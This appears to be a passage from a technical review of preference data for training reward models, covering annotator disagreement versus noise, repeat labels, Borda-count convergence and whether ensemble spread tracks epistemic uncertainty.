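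This assumes that people abstain exactly when they would otherwise have chosen at random. Someone in a hurry may abstain to avoid reading two long answers, and someone eager to please may never abstain. The option also combines reasons for not choosing that a developer may want to treat differently. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would measure the two shares separately. If the same people answer twice with an abstain option, a developer can also check whether the same ones abstain both times, and whether frequent abstainers tend to favour A or B when they do choose.

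It is also generous to assume that annotators with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B and 40% have no preference, but three quarters of those with no preference pick A because it is longer. A then wins 60% of the labels although μ is zero. So if the coin has an unknown bias, we can't even recover the average preference from anonymous labels. Showing the answers in random order cancels out a habit of picking the first one, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

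### How many labels this takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether τ and α for one comparison are above or below chosen cut-offs, and each is at least 0.1 away from its cut-off. Saravanan and colleagues derive numbers of labels that are enough to get both answers right with a given probability. In their formulas, g is the distance to the cut-off and e is the acceptable chance of error.

| Type of data | Sufficient number | With g = 0.1 and e = 0.05 |
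|---|---|---|
| Pairs of labels from the same person | (32/g²) ln(6/e) | 15,320 |
| Anonymous labels | (128/g²) ln(6/e) | 61,280 |
| Labels with an abstain option | (2/g²) ln(6/e) | 958 |

Each pair from the same person takes two judgments, so a single comparison needs about 93,000 judgments. Gleave and Irving's estimate for a whole dataset is 100,000, only slightly more.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The formulas cover the worst case because they hold for every possible population. They also require the estimates to fall within half the distance to the cut-off, although anything less than the full distance would be enough, and this quadruples the numbers. For the 60/40 example, a rough calculation gives a much smaller figure, though still a large one for a single comparison. If each pair scores +1 when its two labels match and −1 when they don't, the scores have a mean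 of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About 250 pairs would then put the estimate of τ within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time, if μ is already well known.

In the same paper's even smaller simulations, Saravanan and colleagues generated 360 artificial comparisons with 512 anonymous labels each, and added between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of labels with an abstain option. A third of the comparisons had a high τ, a third a high α, and a third little of either. Repeats alone did not separate hidden ties from noise, and abstentions alone did not separate persistent disagreement from noise. Only the combination could tell all three groups apart. Their formula would have required about 20,000 repeat pairs per comparison for a guarantee.

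With 64 pairs, the standard error of τ is still about 0.12. The comparisons with little disagreement had a true τ of 0.02, so roughly one in seven of them should get an estimate above the cut-off of 0.15 and be misclassified. Because the labels came from the model itself, the simulations confirm the algebra but can't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

A developer can spend less on labels by pooling similar comparisons, such as all those with one long and one short answer. The rule also holds for averages, so the mean rate at which different people disagree, minus the mean rate at which people contradict themselves, is half the mean τ. This needs only three labels per comparison, two from one person and one from someone else. If every comparison in the pool were like the 60/40 example, 1,000 of them would give the average τ with a standard error of about 0.04. The developer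 would learn how divided people are over the pool as a whole, but not which comparisons divide them.

The developer must count disagreements between people who judged the same comparison, and only then average across comparisons. Suppose that everyone prefers the first answer in half of the pooled comparisons and the second answer in the other half. The first answer wins 50% of all labels, so putting q = 0.5 into 2q(1 − q) gives a disagreement rate of 0.5. Since nobody contradicts themselves, τ is then 1, its maximum, even though no two people disagree about any comparison.

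### Memory and changes of mind

The repeat-label rule requires a person's second answer to be independent of the first, given that person's stable tendencies. Memory is an obvious threat to this assumption. Suppose everyone in a population is equally likely to choose either option, but they all remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Then nobody contradicts themselves, τ comes out as 1, and the population looks exactly like two camps with firm, opposing preferences.

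If annotators remember even some of their first answers, persistent disagreement will be overestimated. In the 60/40 example, people contradicted themselves 20% of the time. If a third of the second answers were copied from memory, the rate without copying would have been 30%, and the true τ would be 0.36 instead of 0.56. Persistent disagreement would then be 38% of the label variance instead of 58%.

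Real changes of mind push the estimate the other way. Suppose two equal camps have firm preferences, but a tenth of each camp switches sides between the first session and the second. The population is evenly divided at both sessions. But 10% of the repeat labels contradict the first ones, so τ comes out as 0.8 rather than 1, and the remaining 0.2 looks like noise.

A longer interval between the two labels reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Asking at several intervals would help a little, but a rise in self-contradiction with the interval could come from either fading memory or changing opinions. There is also no natural point at which a tendency becomes stable, so "persistent" can only mean that a difference lasted as long as the interval. For example, if an annotator prefers short answers because they are impatient all afternoon, the impatience counts towards τ when both labels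 come from that afternoon, but as noise when the second comes a week later.

Saravanan and colleagues point out that two people may label differently because they understood the instructions differently. Even a difference that lasts for years may therefore not be a difference in values.

### What else depends on knowing the annotator

Anonymous labels are also not enough to show which answer people like better on average, if the average takes strength of preference into account. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that each type of person has their own scores and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model or something similar. Under this assumption, someone who nearly always picks B scores it much higher than the other answer.

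Suppose three quarters of annotators choose A 70% of the time, a margin of 0.85, and the remaining quarter choose A only 2% of the time, a margin of −3.89. A wins 53% of the labels, but the average margin is −0.34, so B is the better answer by average score. If instead every annotator chose A 53% of the time, the labels would look the same, but the average margin would be 0.12, in favour of A.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. When there are at least two answers and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous labels, however many labels it has. They also prove that no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as the usual methods do, can reliably estimate how much margins vary between people.

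Knowing which labels came from the same person is enough to get around the second result, even if the labels are on different comparisons. Shirali and colleagues train a network on pairs of labels from the same person to predict the chance that one person makes both of two given choices. They then give the network the same comparison twice. If both choices are for A, its output estimates the average of p², and if they are opposite, it estimates the average of p(1 − p). These two averages add up to q, and subtracting q² from the average of p² gives the variance of p. This is the repeat-label rule, but nobody has to judge the same comparison twice, so memory of a first answer can't affect the second. The network does have to extrapolate, because its training data may contain no repeated comparisons.

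The final step is to divide the variance of p by the squared slope of the logistic function, which converts it into a variance of margins. This approximation can be poor when people differ a lot. For the first population in the 60/40 example, where two camps each choose their favourite 89% of the time, it gives 2.6 instead of the true 4.0.

If every type of person labels every comparison, a reward model can learn the average-score ranking itself by training only on comparisons where all types chose the same answer. The odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, and multiplying odds adds margins, so these unanimous cases depend on the sum of everyone's margins. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average score on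 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. However, the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly must do the same if it is to find the best policy reliably. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these comparisons, but takes more computation and storage.

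### Separating annotators without names

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) separated the preferences of two simulated annotators even without knowing who had given which label. One annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee. Each label came from one of them at random. An ordinary model, which assumes a single annotator, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. A model that assumed two annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry rule, recovered both tastes.

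This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it relies on an assumption that Saravanan and colleagues don't make. In their model, τ and α on one comparison place no limits on τ and α on another. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule on every comparison, the comparisons constrain each other, and a mixture of two people can produce patterns in the labels that no single person would.

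For instance, suppose 60% of labels come from someone who scores hot coffee 3, lukewarm 1 and iced 0, and 40% from someone who scores iced 3, lukewarm 1 and hot 0. Hot then beats lukewarm in 63.6% of labels, and lukewarm beats iced in 48.6%. If a single Bradley-Terry annotator had produced those two percentages, hot would beat iced in 62.3% of labels, but with these two annotators it does so in 59.1%.

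That discrepancy is the only evidence in these three comparisons that there are two annotators. It is so small that, with three drinks, distinguishing it from chance would take roughly 2,500 labels on each comparison. It could also come from one annotator who doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry rule, so the inference depends on the assumed model of how people choose.

Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the number of groups in advance, and that it failed when they moved from coffee temperatures to sentences, with one simulated annotator preferring short sentences and another preferring long ones. They call the general problem open and suggest recording annotator identities where possible. This is much the easier option for a developer who is still collecting labels.

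### What an ensemble agrees on

Most reward models train on anonymous labels, and with enough of them the members of an ensemble converge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on data with "hidden context" converges to ranking answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another candidate. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to how many rivals each voter ranks below them.

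At the minimum of the training loss, slightly changing any one answer's score does not reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, this means that each answer's predicted wins against all other answers add up to its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers with higher scores must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a model that can give each answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. With the penalty included, the loss has only one minimum, so under these conditions every member of an ensemble ends up with the same scores.

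Votes are a crude record of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Leaving it out makes only a marginal difference to those users, but knowing about the grant may decide whether poorer students can afford to go to college.

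Shirali and colleagues give an example with numbers, in which three equally common types of people score summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, because it narrowly wins against both short and long. Against short, types 1 and 3 prefer medium by one point, so each chooses it 73% of the time. Type 2 prefers short by three points and chooses medium 5% of the time. On average, medium is chosen 50.3% of the time, and the same happens against long. Type 2's preference is three times as strong as the others', but a preference of any strength can move the probability of a choice by at most 50 percentage points from an even chance.

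Every fully trained reward model in the ensemble would score medium about 0.013 higher than the other two lengths and predict nearly even odds for every pair. The ensemble's spread would be zero on any scale, even though type 1 picks long over short 98% of the time and type 2 does the opposite. To represent such differences, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number.

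The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the dataset, since it averages over them. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two types of people disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising the share of a third answer among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which a fully trained model ranks the first two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Two ensembles could learn from unlimited labels from the same people, each with members that agree with one another, and still choose different winners because their developers sampled different candidate answers.

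Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using scores they estimated for groups of respondents. In 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and in 136 it could change which option came first.

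## How often people contradict themselves and each other

To measure persistent disagreement by Saravanan and colleagues' rule, a developer needs to know how often two people disagree about a comparison and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. The developer can calculate the first rate from any dataset with several annotators per pair. The second requires repeat labels from the same person. Few researchers have collected these, and the largest collections are about kidney patients rather than chatbot answers.

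### Asking again about chatbot answers

The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. The queries came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both answers in a pair, once with access to facts about the participant and once without. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two about the same.

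People favoured the same answer again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when their first preference had been "much better", and in 58.6% when it had been slight. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that choices flip more often when the margin is small. But the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, and that assumes the 75 comparisons are independent. They aren't really, because they came from only ten people.

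People who failed to repeat a preference may have reversed it or only switched to "about the same", an answer that made up 18% of judgments in the study's main data. Someone answering at random in those proportions would repeat a given preference only 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences were further from chance than a comparison with 50% suggests. People reversed their preference in at most 32% of the 75 comparisons, and possibly in far fewer. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too unstable to test their reward model on, and kept only the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

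In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified accidental repeats in PRISM, whose participants scored answers up to 100. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%), and 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

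Ghafouri and colleagues found the 44 cases by looking for large differences, so they don't show how often people rescore an identical exchange differently. The cases also don't show that anyone would reverse a choice between two answers, because a person who scores strictly one day and generously another can change every score and still rank the answers in the same order.

The greeting may be an example of a hidden tie where people had to give a number. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give without having an opinion. They trace the idea to a 1964 study by Converse, in which many respondents answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later.

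### Larger studies of moral choices

Much better data exist on a different question, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people this question in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, five features described each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers switched the patients' sides at random and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis included the 52 of 82 recruits who answered enough questions.

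*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 404 people, eight features and three to five sessions about 45 hours apart, again with random ordering. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

Both studies define a person's stability as the share of their answers that match their most common one. This differs from the chance that two of their answers match. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The measure also makes erratic people look steadier than they are. If you toss a fair coin six times, the more common side comes up 66% of the time on average, so a person who answered six repeats at random would seem to depart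 from a "usual" answer only 34% of the time. Compared with that 34%, a departure rate of 20% is quite high.

Close comparisons were the least stable here too. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much more priority that person gave one patient than the other. On the comparisons that divided people, stability rose with this difference (a correlation of 0.43). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six repeated comparisons.

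Because many people answered the same comparisons many times, the published averages are enough to estimate persistent disagreement, though Boerstler and colleagues don't do so. For a person with stability s, two answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). Averaged over people, this is

2 × (mean of s − square of the mean − variance of s)

For the first comparison in the table, s had a mean of 0.858 and a standard deviation of 0.141, so the probability that a person contradicted themselves was 0.204. Two different people disagreed with probability 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.465. The persistent share of this disagreement is 1 − 0.204/0.465, or 56%.

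| Comparison | Split between the patients | Two people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive 1 | 63 to 37 | 47% | 20% | 56% |
| Divisive 2 | 53 to 47 | 50% | 19% | 61% |
| Divisive 3 | 72 to 28 | 40% | 17% | 58% |
| Three near-unanimous ones, averaged | over 99 to 1 | 1% | 1% | about zero |

With only 10 to 20 answers per person, the calculation slightly overstates consistency, and correcting for this lowers the three large shares by 2 to 5 percentage points. After the correction, more than half the disagreement on the divisive comparisons is still persistent, while the rare dissent on the near-unanimous ones seems to come from people making mistakes. The researchers chose the first group to produce disagreement and the second to produce agreement, so we can't infer the share for an ordinary comparison from either.

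### What moves the self-contradiction rate

The order of the options can change which one people choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Suppose every annotator always picks the answer on the left. If a developer randomises the sides once for each person and keeps them for the repeat, half the annotators choose A, half choose B, and nobody contradicts themselves, so they look like two groups with firm, opposite preferences. If the developer randomises the sides afresh each time, the same annotators contradict themselves half the time. Their choices then look random, which is closer to the truth, since they have no preference between the answers. Swapping the sides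 on every repeat would expose the habit most clearly, because these annotators would contradict themselves every time. Both kidney studies randomised the sides afresh, so some of the self-contradiction they found may come from a habit of this kind.

Rewording a prompt can change a person's rating too. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

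Fatigue and haste could both make people contradict themselves, but the kidney data give little evidence for haste. Boerstler and colleagues found no significant difference in stability when they left out the quickest answers. On the three divisive comparisons, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. This fits hesitation over a hard choice better than carelessness. Both studies also excluded sessions with failed attention checks, and many recruits dropped out, so those who remained were probably more careful than the average annotator.

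Tiredness can make people more consistent if it leads them to consider fewer features. A person who looks only at years of life gained, for example, will rarely contradict themselves. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps to save effort or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them.

Inconsistent annotators may also lean toward one option. In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. But the scale may explain part of the link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

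Annotators contradict themselves less often when they remember their earlier choices. Wu's experiment gives some idea of how well they remember. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, this page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of the 200 swaps they did not report anything wrong, and many defended the answer they had just rejected.

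If people often fail to recognise their choice moments after making it, few will reproduce it from memory three days later. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the page did not show the two answers side by side. Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since some who reported nothing gave explanations that matched their original answer. Still, memory seems a smaller problem for repeat labels on long texts than for short survey questions.

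Real changes of mind raise the rate of self-contradiction, and there is some evidence that they occur. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on new pairs of patients. Agreement between a person's models from two sessions fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Pure noise would not produce this trend, but fatigue or practice might. The researchers conclude that we can rarely tell why a particular person changed from their choices alone, even over several sessions, and that people would also have to give reasons.

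### Ratings against direct choices

A person can also seem inconsistent because the question has changed. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports two kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. In one, people rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they compared the two answers directly and could call them equal. When the ratings were converted to preferences, with the higher-rated answer preferred and matching ratings treated as "equal", the two kinds of judgment conflicted on 58% of pairs.

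That is startlingly high, but many of the conflicts may not be reversals, because a pair also counts as a conflict when the ratings tie and the direct comparison has a winner. Ties must have been common, since about 80% of ratings were above 4 and people gave many 7s. If the three labels were equally common, random choice would produce conflicts on 67% of pairs, not 50%. Most of the conflicts were also on pairs that annotators saw as close.

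The disagreements between ratings and direct comparisons were not all noise. People tended to rate denser answers higher but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly. One person could make both judgments consistently, repeating each whenever the question took the same form. A repeat label should therefore use the same format as the first. Bansal and colleagues' figure compares two labels for a pair, not two judgments from one person, so it is not a self-contradiction rate in the sense used above.

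### How often people disagree with each other

The most detailed evidence on disagreement between people comes from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained and released the individual labels behind two datasets for which only combined labels had been published. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could declare a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the ratings as the preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

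"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls preferences on a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all chose ties or slight preferences. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

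The 39% and 24% figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from direct choices and the other from ratings, and because the chance that at least one annotator disagrees grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of disagreeing with the usual view, three annotators will split on 27% of pairs, four on 34% and five on 41%.

Cohen's kappa compares how often pairs of annotators agree with how often they would be expected to agree by chance. It is 0 if the two rates are equal and 1 if the annotators always agree. Zhang and colleagues use a version that penalises large differences more than small ones, and report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are low, but neither kappa nor a raw percentage of agreement shows why people disagree.

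### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why, three of the authors read diverging examples and sorted them by cause. They developed their list of causes on 100 examples from each dataset, then independently classified 50 new ones from each. One example could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer described itself and the other showed a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
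| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained with or without a named interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejected physical punishment for pets and the other listed acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
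| Ability | One answer called a garbled sum impossible and the other attempted it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One answer declined to help design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other joined in | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Both answers objected to a loaded question about an ethnic group, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer to a number theory question recommended an unsuitable algorithm | 14% | 24% |

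The table partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement is a matter of taste. Errors appear in only a minority of cases, and even these are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed but thought unimportant. The authors' classifications agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets. The samples are small, so a share of around 40% has a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

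The bigger problem is that nobody was asked twice, so noise alone could explain these rates of divergence. If everyone agrees on which answer is better but each annotator picks the other one 12% of the time, four annotators will split on 40% of pairs. With three annotators, a slip rate of 9% is enough for 25%. Such rates are plausible, since participants in the kidney experiments departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time on the divisive comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' definition also requires at least one significant preference, so the slip rate would have to be somewhat higher, but not so much higher as to rule out noise as the explanation.

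Answers often differ in length even when annotators agree, so when they disagree about a long answer and a short one, length is a plausible cause but not a certain one. The authors classified only diverging pairs, so we can't tell how much more common these differences are when people disagree.

People can contradict themselves for the same sensible reasons they disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Two annotators who gave those scores would seem to have different values. An annotator might also want detail when fresh and brevity an hour later.

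The classification does show that reasonable people could usually differ about some aspect of the answers, which is evidence against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from misclicks and inattention. The pairs with significant preferences on both sides are the most likely to reflect persistent disagreement, since slips that large should be rarer. But even these preferences may be less firm than they sound. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments.

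### Newer data with several annotators

If slips are more common when preferences are weak, a strong preference should better predict what the next person will choose. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. They set aside one annotator's label at a time and looked at cases where the others all favoured the same answer. When the others had only a slight preference on average, the held-out annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. When their average preference was stronger, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases.

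The direction is as expected, but such perfect agreement is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement. HelpSteer3 may have been filtered in a similar way. If the filter removed labels more than two points apart on HelpSteer3's scale of −3 to 3, nobody could oppose two people who had both answered 2, but a −1 could remain beside two slight preferences of 1. This would produce the observed pattern whatever people thought. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result depends on the other annotators being unanimous and does not imply universal agreement.

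Experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428 overall. It ranged from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts, as one would expect if taste plays a part.

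The paper treats the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. This is a mistake, and it matters for reward models generally, because a model can match people's labels more often than people match each other's. If 80% of people prefer A, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts A matches 80% of people. The paper also attributes most of its model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, which the agreement rate can't establish.

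In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that annotators had to reveal it with the mouse. Three people judged each pair. They agreed more when they went back to reread an answer, and less when they took a long time or moved back and forth a lot. In the kidney study, slow responses were also the unstable ones. People may therefore disagree with each other largely on the same comparisons where they contradict themselves. If so, a high rate of disagreement is weak evidence that people hold firm, opposing preferences. Annotators in the blurred-text study also tended to skip the later parts of answers, so some may have disagreed because they had read different text.

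### How much disagreement is persistent

None of these collections of chatbot comparisons has both several annotators per pair and repeat labels from the same people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the more widely used datasets have no repeat labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has them, but its participants judged answers to their own queries, so no second person judged the same pairs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) draws on Infinity-Chat, where 25 annotators rated each answer. It also had eight annotators of its own judge some pairs twice, but they judged how similar the two answers were rather than which was better.

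Rates from different studies can't be combined to estimate persistent disagreement, because the studies used different people, answers and rules for ties. The experts on research reports disagreed with each other 29% of the time, and participants in the memory study failed to repeat their preferences 32% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first would make persistent disagreement negative, which is impossible for a variance.

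So far, the share can therefore be calculated only for kidney patients, where it ranges from about zero on near-unanimous comparisons to somewhat over half on divisive ones. The share for chatbot answers is unknown, but finding it would not require a new dataset. If MultiPref's annotators judged 1,000 of their old pairs again, with the sides re-randomised, the average share could be accurate to within a few percentage points.

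## Testing whether the spread tracks what the model does not know

Nobody knows how much of the disagreement in chatbot labels is persistent, but a developer can still test whether the spread of an ensemble's predictions reflects epistemic uncertainty. If it does, predictions should be worse where the spread is wide, and the right new labels should improve them.

### Four tests

The most direct test compares the spread with the error in the predicted probability, which requires knowing how often people prefer each answer. A developer can also add labels and see whether the spread falls only when the labels are relevant, or try unfamiliar inputs and see whether the spread rises. Another test is to buy labels for the pairs with the widest spread and check whether the model improves faster than it does with labels for random pairs.

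Suppose an ensemble has a wide spread on all three comparisons from the first section. In cases A and B, the spread is wide because similar pairs have only a few labels, and those labels disagree. In case C, it is wide because no label concerned knitting.

| Test | Cases A and B: split labels | Case C: sock pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the average prediction, if that is 0.5 | None, since people split evenly | Large, since people agree |
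| Add labels on similar familiar prompts | Spread narrows | Spread stays wide |
| Add labels on knitting prompts | Spread stays wide | Spread narrows |
| Move to unfamiliar prompts | Such pairs are no more common | Such pairs are more common |
| Buy labels for this kind of pair | Model still predicts half the labels | Model learns to predict nearly all |

Cases A and B share a column because none of these tests separates them if the labels are anonymous. The case C column also assumes that the members make different mistakes. If they all gave the sock pattern 0.5, the error would be just as large, but the spread would be zero.

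### Choosing labels by the spread

Gleave and Irving tried the label-buying test in 2022 on summaries of Reddit posts. People had already labelled 92,858 training comparisons, so the researchers hid the labels and used an ensemble to choose 4,096 to reveal. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that a selection rule rated most informative.

One rule chose the pair for which the members' probabilities had the largest variance. Another picked a member at random and took the comparison that member scored highest. A third did not use the spread and took the pair whose prediction was closest to 0.5. Over five training runs, no rule did significantly better than choosing at random.

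The third rule failed because a prediction near 0.5 may mean that people split evenly, in which case one more label teaches the model little. Gleave and Irving suspected that label noise varied so much between pairs that it hid the epistemic uncertainty. The variance rule was supposed to avoid this problem but may have kept part of it. When members train on resampled labels, the variance of their probabilities is about p(1 − p)/n, which is also largest when people split evenly.

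The same variance rule had worked better for Christiano and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on robot control and Atari games. The rule reduced the number of labels needed on about three quarters of those tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count.

Results with newer language models conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for selecting pairs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rule had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in a small model that lost about ten points of benchmark accuracy, on average, when trained on random pairs.

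This is weak evidence about ensembles, though. The rule first chose prompts where the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs with the largest margin between the two answers. A large margin means the model is confident about the winner, which is almost the opposite of a wide spread. The labels also came from AI judges, so the experiment didn't include the noise of human annotators.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results with a new rule for choosing uncertain pairs. The rule consistently improved on existing methods, both in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several answers. Selecting pairs by uncertainty can therefore help, at least with the right rule.

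A failed label-buying test is hard to interpret because the spread may be poor, the rule may use it badly, or all the pairs may be about equally informative. Gleave and Irving considered all three explanations and designed a second experiment to examine the spread on its own.

### Error against known probabilities

They trained a reward model, the "oracle", on all the human labels, then replaced those labels with random draws from its predictions. For example, if the oracle gave summary A a probability of 0.7, each draw had a 70% chance of choosing A. Because they knew the true probabilities behind the new labels, they could train an ensemble on some of these labels and compare its predictions with those probabilities.

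The error measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is roughly the extra loss from using the ensemble's probability instead of the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. Resampling the labels made no significant difference.

Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so Gleave and Irving conclude that the spread explains at most 13% of the variance in error (strictly, in the ranks of the errors). Suppose you drew two pairs at random and bet that the one with the wider spread had the larger error. If spread and error have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, you would win about 62% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, and about 58% with a correlation of 0.25.

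That is not much better than chance, but even a perfect spread would not always identify the pair with the larger error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the spread gives their typical size on each pair exactly. A pair whose typical error is twice another's would have the larger actual error only 70% of the time. If its typical error is one and a half times the other's, the figure is 63%. A correlation of 0.36 could therefore come from a good spread on pairs that differ little in true uncertainty.

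The variance and the divergence are also on mismatched scales. With n labels per pair, sampling error produces an expected divergence of about 1/(2n), whether people split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. But the variance in probabilities is about five times as large for the even split, so that pair would appear much more uncertain even though the expected divergence is the same. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) would remove this mismatch.

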